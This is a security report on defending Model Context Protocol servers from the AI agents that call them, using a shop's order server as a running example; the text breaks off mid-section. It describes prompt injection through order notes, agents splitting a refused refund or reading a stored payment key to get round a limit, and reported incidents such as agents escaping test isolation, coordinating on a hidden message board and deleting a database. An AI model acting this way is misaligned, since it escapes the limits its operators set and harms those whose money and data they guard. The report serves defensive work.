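# Protecting Model Context Protocol servers from the agents that call them

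## How an MCP server offers tools to an agent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to call outside software, for instance to search a database, read a file or make a payment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards. The protocol's maintainers publish its specification in dated revisions. The current revision is dated 28 July 2026, and the next should follow on 30 March 2027, according to a release planning post from Model Context Protocol (2026).

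Use of the protocol has grown quickly. On the day of the July release, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build MCP programs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reports over 400 million a month, a fourfold increase during the year, and more than 950 servers in Claude's own directory. Both download figures come from parties with a stake in the protocol, and downloads don't measure deployments, since automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. In the release post, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, gives more concrete evidence of use, saying that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries Honeycomb handles each month.

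### The parts, and a shop's order server

An agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop, together with the software that runs the loop. The model reads a task, chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again until it produces a final answer. The host is the application in which the agent runs, such as a coding tool or a chat assistant. The host runs a separate client for each server, and the client communicates with that server over MCP. The server is the program that offers tools over MCP and carries out the calls it accepts. A tool call is a single request that names a tool and supplies its arguments.

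Take an online shop that keeps its orders in a database and gives its staff an AI assistant for customer support. The assistant (the "support agent" from here on, meaning the software and not a person) reaches the database through an order server with four tools:

- `search_orders` finds orders by customer name, email address or date.
- `read_order` returns one order in full, including any note the customer typed at checkout.
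- `refund_order` sends money back to the customer.
- `export_customers` produces a file of every customer's name, address and purchase history.

The first two tools only read data. `refund_order` spends the shop's money, and one successful call to `export_customers` could leak the whole customer list. MCP servers can also offer resources (data for the application to read) and prompts (ready-made templates), but an agent usually changes things outside its host through tools.

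Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the specification, assigns most of the hard work to the host, which manages the clients, handles the user's consent, enforces security policies and keeps the conversation. Servers, by design, should be "extremely easy to build". This division is a disadvantage for server operators because the host usually belongs to somebody else. If a server is open to many hosts, its operator did not write them, cannot inspect them and may not know which one is calling.

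### One call from start to finish

The exchange normally begins with a listing. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The order server's entry for refunds might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order to the card that paid for it.",
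  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount in pounds" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The host puts these definitions into the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next output. This makes `refund_order` available to the model, and the wording of the description affects when the model picks it.

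*Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lets a server leave out tools that the caller lacks permission to use, so a trainee's assistant might get a list without `refund_order`. The server still has to refuse calls to that tool, because leaving it off the list does not block it. The protocol does not require clients to fetch the list before calling a tool, clients may keep an old copy for as long as the server's caching hint allows, and any software that has the tool's name can send it.

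A staff member types that the kettle on order 10482 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The model calls `read_order` to find the price, then writes a call to `refund_order` with two arguments, the order number and 38.50. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which tool to use and when, based on whatever is in its context.

The client sends the model's choice to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server checks the request, tells the shop's payment provider to issue the refund, and returns a result containing a line of text that reports the refund and an `isError` flag set to false. The client adds this result to the model's context, alongside the staff member's message and everything else, and the model either makes another call or writes its reply.

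A tool call can fail in two ways. An unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a protocol error, which the model can seldom fix. A request to refund more than the order's price would instead produce a tool execution error, which is an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a written explanation. Clients should pass that explanation to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. Operators should therefore expect the agent to try again after a refusal, and should write error messages assuming the agent will use them. The server can also reply that it needs more input before it can finish. For example, it may ask the user for confirmation through the client, which MCP calls elicitation.

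The Model Context Protocol specification recommends (SHOULD) that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. It requires (MUST) servers to validate all inputs, apply access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. A host that sends every call, including the refund, without showing it to anyone goes against the recommendations but breaks no requirement. The order server has no standard way to tell a host that sends calls unseen from one that lets a person review them.

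### What the request contains

Here is the refund as it would reach a remote server under the July 2026 revision. The layout follows the example in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, with the shop's values filled in and the headers for credentials and reply formats added:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
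MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: refund_order

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "10482", "amount": 38.50 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "SupportDesk", "version": "2.3"
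      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The HTTP headers are above the blank line. The body below it is in JSON-RPC, a simple convention for writing a function call as structured text.

| Field | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| `Content-Type`, `Accept` | Format of the request, and the reply formats the client can read | Client |
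| `Authorization` | The caller's access token | Client, which got it from an issuer |
| `MCP-Protocol-Version`, `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Copies of three values from the body | Client |
| `jsonrpc` | Version of the message convention | Client |
| `id` | Number that matches the reply to the request | Client |
| `method` | The operation, here a tool call | Client |
| `name` | The tool | Model |
| `arguments` | The tool's inputs | Model |
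| `protocolVersion` | The MCP revision in use (required) | Client |
| `clientInfo` | Name and version of the client software (optional) | Client |
| `clientCapabilities` | Optional features the client supports (required) | Client |

The `Authorization` line carries an access token, a credential sent with a request to show what permissions the caller has. It is unrelated to the tokens into which language models divide text. A scope is one named permission on an access token, such as `orders:read`. Authentication means establishing who is calling, and authorization means deciding what that caller may do. The HTTP header is named after authorization, but the token in it is usually used for both.

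The token is the only item in this request that the server can check against an outside authority. The rest is the caller's own description of itself and what it wants. `clientInfo` is the field most likely to mislead, because it looks like an identity. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the page on the base protocol, the sender fills in this field itself and the protocol does not verify it. The field is meant for display, logging and debugging, and implementations should not rely on it for security decisions. A home-made script can call itself SupportDesk 2.3, so an order server that permits `export_customers` only to clients with a trusted name effectively leaves that tool unrestricted.

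The `clientCapabilities` field calls for similar caution. A client that lists elicitation there declares that it can ask a user questions, but the field doesn't prove that a user is present or that the answers will come from a user.

In an ordinary host, the model writes only the tool name and arguments, and the client library adds the metadata. According to the Model Context Protocol TypeScript SDK documentation, the client attaches this metadata to every outgoing request automatically. The Python reference, Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, marks the same keys as "SDK-managed". A misbehaving model therefore cannot choose its own `clientInfo` when it calls tools through the normal route, but anyone who writes the client, or bypasses it by composing the HTTP request by hand, can.

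The three duplicated headers exist for gateways, intermediaries that receive MCP requests and apply policy before passing them to servers. With the method and tool name in the headers, a gateway can route or refuse a call without parsing the body. A sender could try to get around the gateway's policy by writing `search_orders` in the header and `refund_order` in the body, so Model Context Protocol requires the server to compare the two and reject the request if they disagree. This comparison catches only inconsistency, since the same sender wrote both copies. A gateway that decides on headers alone also depends on the server to make the comparison.

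A server must also reject a request that lacks either required metadata field. The abbreviated example in the July release post omits both, so developers who copy it will have their requests rejected.

### What the server never receives

The request is short, and most of what would explain it stays in the host. One of the design principles in Model Context Protocol's architecture page is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. For the order server this means that four things are missing when the refund arrives:

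- the user's request, so the server cannot compare the call with what the staff member asked for;
- the rest of the conversation, including any documents, emails or web pages the agent has read;
- the model's reasoning about why a refund was the right step;
- the other tools in use, such as an email tool through which the agent could send an exported file out of the company.

The rule protects the user's privacy. A user who connects a weather service to an assistant does not want that service to read their correspondence. But the rule also leaves the server with very little information for judging a request. Suppose that nobody asked for a refund on order 10482, and the agent got the idea from text in a web page. The `tools/call` request could be identical to the one above.

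An operator might add a `reason` argument to `refund_order` to try to recover some of the context. This can help a person who reviews the log later, but it is weak evidence because the model that chose the call also writes the reason, and a manipulated model can supply a plausible one.

### Two ways to carry the messages

MCP messages have the same meaning however they are sent. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the specification's page on transports, defines two standard ways to send them.

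The first is stdio, short for standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine, writes messages to the server's input and reads replies from its output, one message per line. This uses no network or HTTP headers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), MCP's original setting was a single AI application, such as Claude Desktop, communicating with a local process.

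Streamable HTTP is the transport for remote services. The server runs independently, can be hosted on the operator's own machines, and serves many clients through one web address. Each message from a client is a separate HTTP request. The server replies with a single JSON object, or with a stream that reports progress and ends with the result. A shop whose whole support team shares one order server would use this transport, as the order server in the examples does.

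The two also differ in how credentials reach the server. Model Context Protocol recommends that HTTP implementations follow its authorization framework and that stdio servers take credentials from their environment (the settings a process inherits when it starts). Both recommendations are again worded as SHOULD, so a remote server that accepts anonymous calls can still conform to the specification. An operator therefore cannot assume that anything checks tokens just because a server supports MCP.

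### From sessions to self-contained requests

Before July 2026, a remote server could treat a run of calls as a session. Under the November 2025 revision, the client opened with an `initialize` message, the server answered with a session identifier, and the client repeated that identifier on each later request. The identifier tied the client to the machine that had issued it. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained when it published the release candidate that a service spread over several machines therefore needed routing rules to send each client back to the right machine, and a shared session store.

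The July revision removes both the opening exchange and the session, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. The project now calls the protocol stateless, meaning that each request contains everything needed to process it, including its protocol version and capabilities. Any machine can therefore answer the request.

The change was made for scaling, but it also affects what a server may assume about its caller. Model Context Protocol forbids servers to rely on earlier requests over the same connection for context such as the client's identity. A client may also mix requests from unrelated tasks on one connection, so a server cannot treat the connection as a single conversation. Under the new protocol, a server therefore cannot check the caller once at the start and trust the connection from then on. The order server has to decide on the refund using the information sent with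 that request and its own records.

A server may keep records of earlier calls even though the protocol is stateless. The protocol no longer provides sessions, which used to link calls automatically, so a server that needs to connect one call with the next can issue a handle, an identifier that the model passes back later as an ordinary argument. Operators who still accept clients built for older revisions will have to handle both session-based and stateless traffic for some time.

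### Two directions of threat

Many attacks on agents use prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable marker separating them.

A malicious server can attack an agent, and harm its user, by writing a tool description that steers the model towards harmful actions or by returning results with hidden instructions. To guard against this danger, the specification requires clients to treat annotations, which are a server's statements about how its tools behave, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The host and the client are responsible for defending against these attacks.

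An agent can also threaten the server it calls, and this report covers that threat. It assumes that the server is honest and the systems behind it are worth protecting, but that the agent may send harmful requests because of an attacker, a mistake or its user's intent. The server's operator does not control the model, the host or the material the agent reads.

A customer can type instructions for the support agent into an order's note field at checkout. Days later, the agent calls `read_order` for an unrelated reason, and the order server returns the note. If the agent follows the instructions, the same server next receives a well-formed call to `export_customers` with a valid access token.

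## How an agent becomes a threat to the server

A planted note is one possible cause of that call to `export_customers`. The same request could come from a thief with a copied access token, a dishonest employee's script, or an agent that misread a harmless task. Before choosing defences, the shop needs a threat model, which describes what is worth protecting, where requests come in, and what an adversary knows and can do.

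### What the shop stands to lose

| Asset | On the order server | Example of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Names, addresses, purchase histories | An outsider obtains the full customer list |
| Actions with lasting effects | Refunds | Money goes to an account the shop cannot recover it from |
| Upstream credentials | The payment provider's key, the database password | Someone with the key issues refunds without using the server |
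| The machine | Its files, processor and internal network | A hostile argument makes the server run a command |
| Availability | Capacity to answer staff, paid calls to the payment provider | A looping agent slows the service and runs up a bill |

Upstream credentials are the keys and passwords the server uses to log in to the systems behind it. They usually permit more than any one user's token does. For example, the server checks a support worker's refunds, but anyone who holds the payment provider's key can bypass those checks. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, IBM and Anthropic, warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) that MCP servers often collect credentials for many services in one place and so become valuable targets.

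Threats to availability can also be financial. An attacker can deliberately trigger large numbers of paid calls, which the Coalition calls "denial of wallet." The US National Security Agency's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) adds that an adversary can exhaust a server with legitimate but very complex tasks. An operator may struggle to tell such an attack from ordinary heavy use.

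### Where requests come in, and what to assume about the sender

The sender of a tool call supplies the tool name, arguments, metadata and access token, and can use any of them to attack the server. Handles, such as the identifier of a half-finished export, are a less obvious entry point, since a different caller might guess or copy one. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers should therefore check on every call that the caller is entitled to use the handle.

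Elicitation, in which the server requests information from the user, is another route for attack. The client repeats the tool call with the user's answer and any state the server sent with the request, so whoever controls the client can alter both.

Order notes are an entry point too, although they reach the database through the shop's website and never arrive over MCP.

It is safest to assume the attacker knows the order server's tools, since a former employee could pass on the tool list. Error messages can reveal more. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes servers whose errors expose internal file paths and software versions, which help an attacker work out what the server is running.

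The attacker can also send any request in any order, try again after a refusal and run many agents at once. Checks can only work if the attacker has some limits. The attacker here cannot forge a token from the shop's issuer, has no login on the server's machine and does not set the server's rules.

Those limits suit a remote server, but they don't protect a local server on the stdio transport because a malicious client has full control over the server process it started, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*. The project does not count this as a vulnerability. An operator who wants protection from a local client has to run the server somewhere that client cannot reach.

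### An attacker runs the agent

When the user is the attacker, they choose the model, its instructions and the client, or send requests from a script without a model. On the order server, this could be a dishonest employee using the genuine token for their own staff account. They might search for friends' orders and refund them, or call `export_customers` to see whether the server refuses.

The server receives a valid token with ordinary permissions, and metadata that may match SupportDesk's exactly. If anything reveals the attacker, it will probably be the pattern of calls, such as order numbers requested in sequence, repeated refusals, or a faster pace than any support worker would need.

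Some MCP servers accept calls without authentication. Knostic, a security firm, found more than 1,800 of them on the public internet, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025). An attacker needs no valid credential to call such a server, and the operator can't cut the attacker off by closing an account.

### Prompt injection steers an honest user's agent

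In this case the user is honest and the token is the user's own. The attacker has no access to the agent or its settings and can only write into material the agent will read. Errico and colleagues give the example of a support ticket that contains a request for help with a bug and instructions for the agent to gather logs from every data warehouse it can reach and upload them to an outside address. The planted order note works the same way.

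The order server receives a `read_order` call and, shortly afterwards, an `export_customers` call from a staff member's agent. A staff member preparing a mailing could produce the same two calls. The note that carried the instructions is in the shop's own database, where an investigator could find it later. If the instructions had come from an email or a web page, the server would have no record of them.

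Errico and colleagues also use Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the conditions under which an agent can leak data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The order server supplies the customer list and the untrusted notes. An email tool on another server can provide the external communication. The order server cannot detect whether the agent has such a tool, so its operator cannot rule out a leak by inspecting only that server's tools.

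### A thief presents a stolen token

MCP access tokens are normally bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. According to the protocol's authorization guidance (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an attacker might steal one from the client's storage or from the server's caches and logs. *MCP Top 10*, a draft list of risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, adds the model's memory to these sources. Prompt injection may extract a token that has entered the text the model works from.

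The specification requires a server to check that each token was issued for that server. This check stops a thief who uses a token stolen from a staff member's calendar service. It doesn't stop a thief who uses a token stolen from the support agent, because the shop's issuer created that token for the order server.

When a thief uses a stolen token, the server receives a valid token that names a real employee, who may not know about the call. An unfamiliar network address or a call at an odd hour could raise suspicion, but a legitimate agent hosted in the cloud may also change address and work at night. The NSA points out that the specification sets no binding rules for refreshing, revoking or limiting the reuse of tokens. How long a thief can keep using a stolen token depends largely on the issuer's settings.

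### An agent exceeds its task

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. A staff member might ask the agent to "sort out the cracked kettles", meaning two complaints from that morning, and the agent finds sixty orders for the same kettle and refunds them all. In another case, the shop limits each refund to £200. The agent requests a £380 refund for an espresso machine, and the server refuses with an error that states the limit. The agent then requests two refunds of £190, each within the limit.

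Errico and colleagues use the term "helpful agent as inadvertent adversary" for an agent that sends well-formed calls to complete its task, but in doing so may disclose data, use a more powerful tool than it needs, or look for another way to do it when the server blocks the first. They distinguish this from a software bug, which contradicts the program's logic, and from a misconfiguration, which exposes something the operator didn't mean to expose.

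An agent can threaten a server even when its token is valid and belongs to an honest user who did ask for something. The server receives a series of acceptable calls, perhaps faster than a person would make them, or a changed request straight after a refusal. An agent under prompt injection could produce the same record. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, argues that this blurs the distinction between attacks and accidents in MCP. An injected document can lead a model to mistakenly treat the deletion of a database as authorised, and a model that invents details about a tool's parameters can leak data without an attack.

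Any of these causes could produce an `export_customers` call with a valid token, and the server has to allow or refuse the call without knowing which one did. The cause matters more afterwards, when the shop chooses a remedy. The shop can close the dishonest employee's account, or revoke the stolen token and find the leak. If the agent was under injection, the shop has to remove the note, because revoking the token achieves little if the agent gets a new one and reads the same note again. An overreaching agent needs narrower permissions or a limit on totals. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends that operators enforce scope at a point they control rather than depend on the calling agent's good behaviour.

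### How published threat models treat the agent

Most threat models for MCP cover both malicious servers and malicious callers, but they disagree about where the agent belongs. In OWASP's list, which is still in beta, the agent is mainly something that an outsider exploits. Three of the ten risks apply directly to the order server: agent permissions that grow excessive over time, commands built by an agent from untrusted input, and missing checks on identity or access. The list has no entry for an agent that does damage unprompted.

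Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe 38 threats in *MCP-38*. For each layer of the protocol, they considered what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust, and they kept only threats for which they found documented evidence of a successful attack. This filter excludes speculation, but it also tends to exclude harms that have no attacker, because the evidence came from vulnerability records, security advisories, researchers' trial attacks and reports of poisoned tools in server registries. The category closest to the overreaching agent is "Access Control & Logic Drift", but its typical case still involves an attacker, who shifts the goal of an agent with broad permissions.

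In its May 2026 sheet, the NSA treats the agent as a component that others should not trust automatically. It puts agents, plugins, models and end users in different trust zones, each with its own assumptions and controls. It advises operators to regard any tool execution as potentially high-risk and to check inputs against both a schema and the context in which the server will use them. Some of the sheet's warnings about sessions concern a mechanism that the July revision removed.

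The Coalition for Secure AI lists "overreliance on the LLM" (large language model) among the seven threats it considers unique to MCP. This occurs when a developer builds an overly permissive tool and trusts the model to call it safely. The Coalition warns that prompt injection can manipulate even capable models, that models make errors of judgment, and that a weaker model with fewer safeguards may replace the one the developer had in mind. A server cannot reliably detect such a replacement. The Coalition also warns that passing text through a model does not make it safe, since the model may reword a hostile input and leave the hostile part working.

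Syed turns the same conclusion into a rule that servers must treat all tool-call parameters as untrusted, because anyone who influences what the model reads can influence the parameters. Syed's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and it expires on 3 December 2026 unless a newer version replaces it.

Errico and colleagues go furthest by listing the agent itself as an adversary, alongside people who inject content and people who distribute compromised servers. Syed's rule is not enough against such an agent. A server that distrusts every parameter will reject a malformed order number or a refund above the limit, but the two £190 refunds have no invalid parameters. The operator also has to distrust the agent's choice of action and look at several calls together.

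The MCP project has not yet settled on its own threat model. According to Model Context Protocol, the remit of the project's Security Interest Group includes developing a shared view of attack surfaces, and one of the layers it lists is "caller governance".

### Does the specification set security requirements?

Syed's draft also wrongly claims that the MCP specification contains no normative security requirements. A normative requirement binds anyone who claims to follow the standard, and is marked by the word MUST in capitals. The four duties that the current revision places on servers, from validating inputs to sanitising outputs, all carry a MUST. The revision of 5 November 2024 had the same four. Servers that use the authorization framework also MUST check that a token was issued for them.

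The draft would have had a stronger case if it had criticised how little these requirements specify. The list of duties includes "proper access controls" but doesn't define them, and it gives no figure for the rate limit. Authorization as a whole is optional. The NSA quotes the project's statement that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". An order server that gave every caller the customer list would arguably break the specification, but ordinary clients would still work with it and nothing in the protocol would flag the violation.

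One of the draft's requirements is already out of date. It forbids servers to process tool calls before the `initialize` exchange is complete, but the July 2026 revision of the protocol, published a month after the draft, has no such exchange, so a server built for that revision could not comply.

### Agents that acted without authorization in 2025 and 2026

The cases below concern what agents did, though lists of MCP incidents often include events in which no agent overstepped. In May 2025, for example, a flaw in the MCP server of the work-management software company Asana mixed data between customers and affected up to 1,000 organisations, according to the Coalition.

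Shen and colleagues describe a real-world attack in early 2025 that used MCP against users of GitHub, the code-hosting service. Attackers put malicious files in public repositories, and a developer's agent read one through an MCP tool. The agent, which had valid credentials throughout, then used a second tool to take data from private repositories. The NSA's source for the weakness in GitHub's server is a write-up by Invariant Labs, a security firm, so at least part of this record may rest on a demonstration rather than an actual theft. According to the NSA, the harm was possible because users gave the tools blanket access to both public and private repositories.

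Researchers showed the same weakness with Supabase, a database service. They planted instructions in support-ticket data and got coding tools such as Cursor to expose private tables, again through an MCP server, which had direct access to the database. The Coalition attributes the result to excessive tools and privileges. This was an experiment with no reported victims, but its design closely resembles the case of the shop's order notes.

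The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was much larger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, against the goals of their assigned tasks.

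According to OpenAI's technical report, as covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full administrative control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials from Hugging Face and could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The agents began by exceeding their task and ended up with access to credentials, so a service that received one could have mistaken the agent for the credential's rightful holder.

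Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis focusing on how the agents used a secret messaging board to collaborate on the attack. OpenAI, which had first disclosed the board on 5 August, asked the firms to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Axios reports that the agents found another vulnerability beneath their test environment on 19 July, after that period.

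According to OpenAI, the agents exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and then accessed the internet without authorisation. The incident is therefore evidence of what agents may attempt, not of a flaw in MCP. It is also an extreme case because the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, so it cannot show how often an ordinary support agent would overstep. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI concluded it was a failure of alignment (the models did not act as their developer intended) as much as of security.

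OpenAI says in the technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe, though this is the company's assessment of its own product. Even if it is correct, those guardrails did not protect Hugging Face, because they belonged to the company running the agents. A server operator cannot tell from a request whether the caller's guardrails are switched on.

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. Those disclosures do not by themselves show that the models got in through MCP or that MCP had a flaw.

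## Where the server stands and whether calls can go round it

The shop can write its £200 refund limit into the order server in a few lines of code. The limit only works if the agent has no other way to reach the payment provider, and that depends on where the server runs and where the shop keeps its credentials.

Security engineers have a classical test for a check of this kind, which goes back to a 1972 study that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. They use the term "reference monitor" for the component that decides whether a program may use a protected resource. It has to meet three conditions:

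- every access to the resource passes through it;
- the party it controls cannot alter it;
- it is small enough for people to verify.

For the shop, the protected resources are the customer database and the account with the payment provider. The controlled party is the agent and any program it can start. The table applies the three conditions to four ways of deploying the order server.

| Arrangement | Does every access pass through the check? | Can the agent alter the check? | How much is there to verify? |
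|---|---|---|---|
| Local stdio server | No, if the agent can run commands or read files | Yes, because both run under the same account | Little, but this is no help if the agent can avoid the check |
| Local server in a sandbox | Yes, if the credentials exist only behind the barrier | Only with administrator rights | The server and the sandbox's settings |
| Remote server | Yes, if the agent can find no other route or credential | Only through a flaw or the right to publish new code | The server and its libraries |
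| Gateway in front of several servers | Only if the servers refuse all other callers | Only through a flaw or access to the gateway's settings | The gateway and its rules |

### A local server under the user's account

Suppose the shop installs a copy of the order server on each support worker's laptop. SupportDesk, the host, starts the server under the worker's account and communicates with it over stdio. The server needs the payment provider's key and the database password, so SupportDesk keeps both in a configuration file and passes them to the server at startup.

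Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that most MCP servers take their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, often through a configuration file that the host manages. Trail of Bits found this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab.

Now give the agent a shell, a tool for running commands on the laptop, which coding agents normally have. The espresso machine refund could then go like this:

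1. The agent calls `refund_order` for £380, and the server refuses with an error that states the £200 limit.
2. The agent looks for the cause of the error and opens SupportDesk's configuration file, which the worker's account is allowed to read.
3. The agent finds the payment provider's key and sends the provider an ordinary web request for a £380 refund.
4. The provider receives a valid key and pays.

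The order server's log ends with the refusal. The agent could also have edited the server's code to raise the limit, or used the database password to copy the customer table without calling `export_customers`. None of this requires an attacker, since an agent trying to finish its task might treat each step as troubleshooting.

Model Context Protocol warns that the SDK's stdio transport "is not a sandbox", but a stdio server can still be adequate in some cases. If the agent has no shell, file access or browser, it may have no way round the server, though the host decides which tools the agent has and the server cannot check. A stdio server can also be adequate if it only opens the worker's own documents, because bypassing it gives the agent no access that the worker's account didn't already have. The order server is different because it holds a key that permits more than the worker is allowed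 to do.

For *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), the security firm Astrix analysed more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 88% need credentials, 53% rely on long-lived static secrets such as API keys, and only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard through which a server can obtain short-lived credentials with limited permissions. Astrix also found that 79% of the API keys reach the server through environment variables.

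Astrix, which sells protection for credentials of this kind, examined published code rather than running servers in its October 2025 survey. The survey therefore cannot show how many companies deploy these servers, or how often an agent on the same machine could read the secrets. It suggests, though, that the laptop in the example is an ordinary case.

### The dispute over how stdio servers start

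A host starts a stdio server by running a command from its configuration, such as one that launches Python with a particular file. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described this mechanism as a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. The firm objects that the official SDKs run whatever command they receive. If the command does something other than start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run.

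This is harmless while a developer writes the command, but dangerous when a product lets somebody else supply it. OX Security says its researchers ran commands on six live platforms, including Letta AI, a service for building agents. Letta's settings page offered only remote connections, but the researchers altered the page's request to specify a stdio server, and Letta's production machines ran their command.

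Anthropic did not accept that this was a vulnerability. It told OX that an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Anthropic and LangChain, whose software connects agents to MCP servers, called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later published a security policy that advises caution with stdio and makes developers responsible for securing their own code.

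Anthropic's reply fits a desktop application, where the person who approves the command also owns the machine that will run it. Approval protects that person only if the host asks for it properly. OX reports that in Windsurf, a coding tool, injected instructions could change the configuration file without the user seeing the change. But OX says Windsurf was the only coding tool in which the attack needed no action from the user, which somewhat supports Anthropic's position for the other tools.

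The reply does little for a platform like Letta, where customers supply commands that run on the company's machine. OX's proposals would help that company. One would let developers set a list of allowed commands, and a user's input could only select from it. The list would have to specify each command's arguments too. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had already restricted which programs could run, but OX got past the restriction by passing its own instructions through an option of a permitted program.

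Other readers of the research also place the danger in the product around the SDK. Cantina, another security firm, says the risk is in products that let a model, a user or a writable configuration file influence the launch command. Smimite, who audited his own project's MCP server in response to the research, found that the technical claim was narrower than the headline suggested. OX estimates that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable, but the figure is hard to assess because its announcement doesn't explain the calculation.

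Neither account is much use to the operator of a remote order server, because the command runs on the machine that launches the stdio server. The shop has more reason to worry if it installs the order server on laptops, because anyone who can change SupportDesk's configuration, including a prompt-injected agent, can then start a program that reads the payment key.

### A local server in a sandbox

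A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can read, change and connect to. Containers, which package a program with its own files and settings, are a common kind of sandbox. Trend Micro's *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure* recommends them for MCP servers.

Running the order server in a container limits the damage a compromised server can do to the laptop, but it doesn't necessarily keep the agent out of the server. If the worker's account can manage containers, the agent can usually print the container's settings, including the payment key, or open a shell inside the container.

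The barrier must separate the agent from the credentials to protect the server. The shop could put the agent in the sandbox and block its access to the configuration file, the server's process and the payment provider's address. Or it could run the server under a separate account on the laptop, with files that the worker's account cannot read.

With a separate account, the server can start on its own instead of as SupportDesk's subprocess. This can work with MCP because, according to Model Context Protocol, the stdio message format works unchanged over Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine.

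Both designs fail if the agent can use administrator rights. Many developers have these rights on their own computers, and an agent that runs commands under their account may be able to use them. A dishonest worker who controls the laptop can also disable the barrier by hand. A local sandbox is therefore a reasonable defence against an honest worker's agent but a poor one against a dishonest worker.

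### Moving the credentials to a remote machine

Suppose the shop moves the order server, the payment key and the database password to a machine it controls. The laptop then holds only an access token for the order server, with that worker's permissions.

The agent requests the £380 refund and gets the same refusal. It searches the laptop again and finds the access token. With the token, it can write a script that calls the order server directly, bypassing SupportDesk and all its guardrails. But the order server still applies the £200 limit. The payment provider won't accept the token, because the provider didn't issue it.

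This arrangement can meet the first condition of the test, but only if the shop closes the other routes to the same money and data. For example:

- An old configuration file or deployment script on the laptop may still contain the payment key.
- The worker's browser may be logged in to the payment provider's website, where an agent that controls the browser can issue refunds.
- The database may accept connections from any computer on the office network.
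- The shop's own administration website may allow refunds without the £200 limit.

Copying the refund limit into the administration website would close one of these routes but leave the others open. The shop also has to replace any key that was ever on the laptops, since a copied key still works after the file is deleted.

The second condition depends on who can change the server's code. A support worker's agent cannot change it, but a developer's coding agent might be able to publish a new version of the order server that lacks the limit. The shop can prevent this by requiring a person to approve changes to the code that makes the decision.

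The third condition is harder to meet, because a remote server usually includes a web framework, a database library and a lot of code unrelated to refunds. One solution is to put the refund check and the payment key in a small separate service. Then a flaw in the order search would not directly expose the key, and a reviewer would have much less code to read.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

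In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing.

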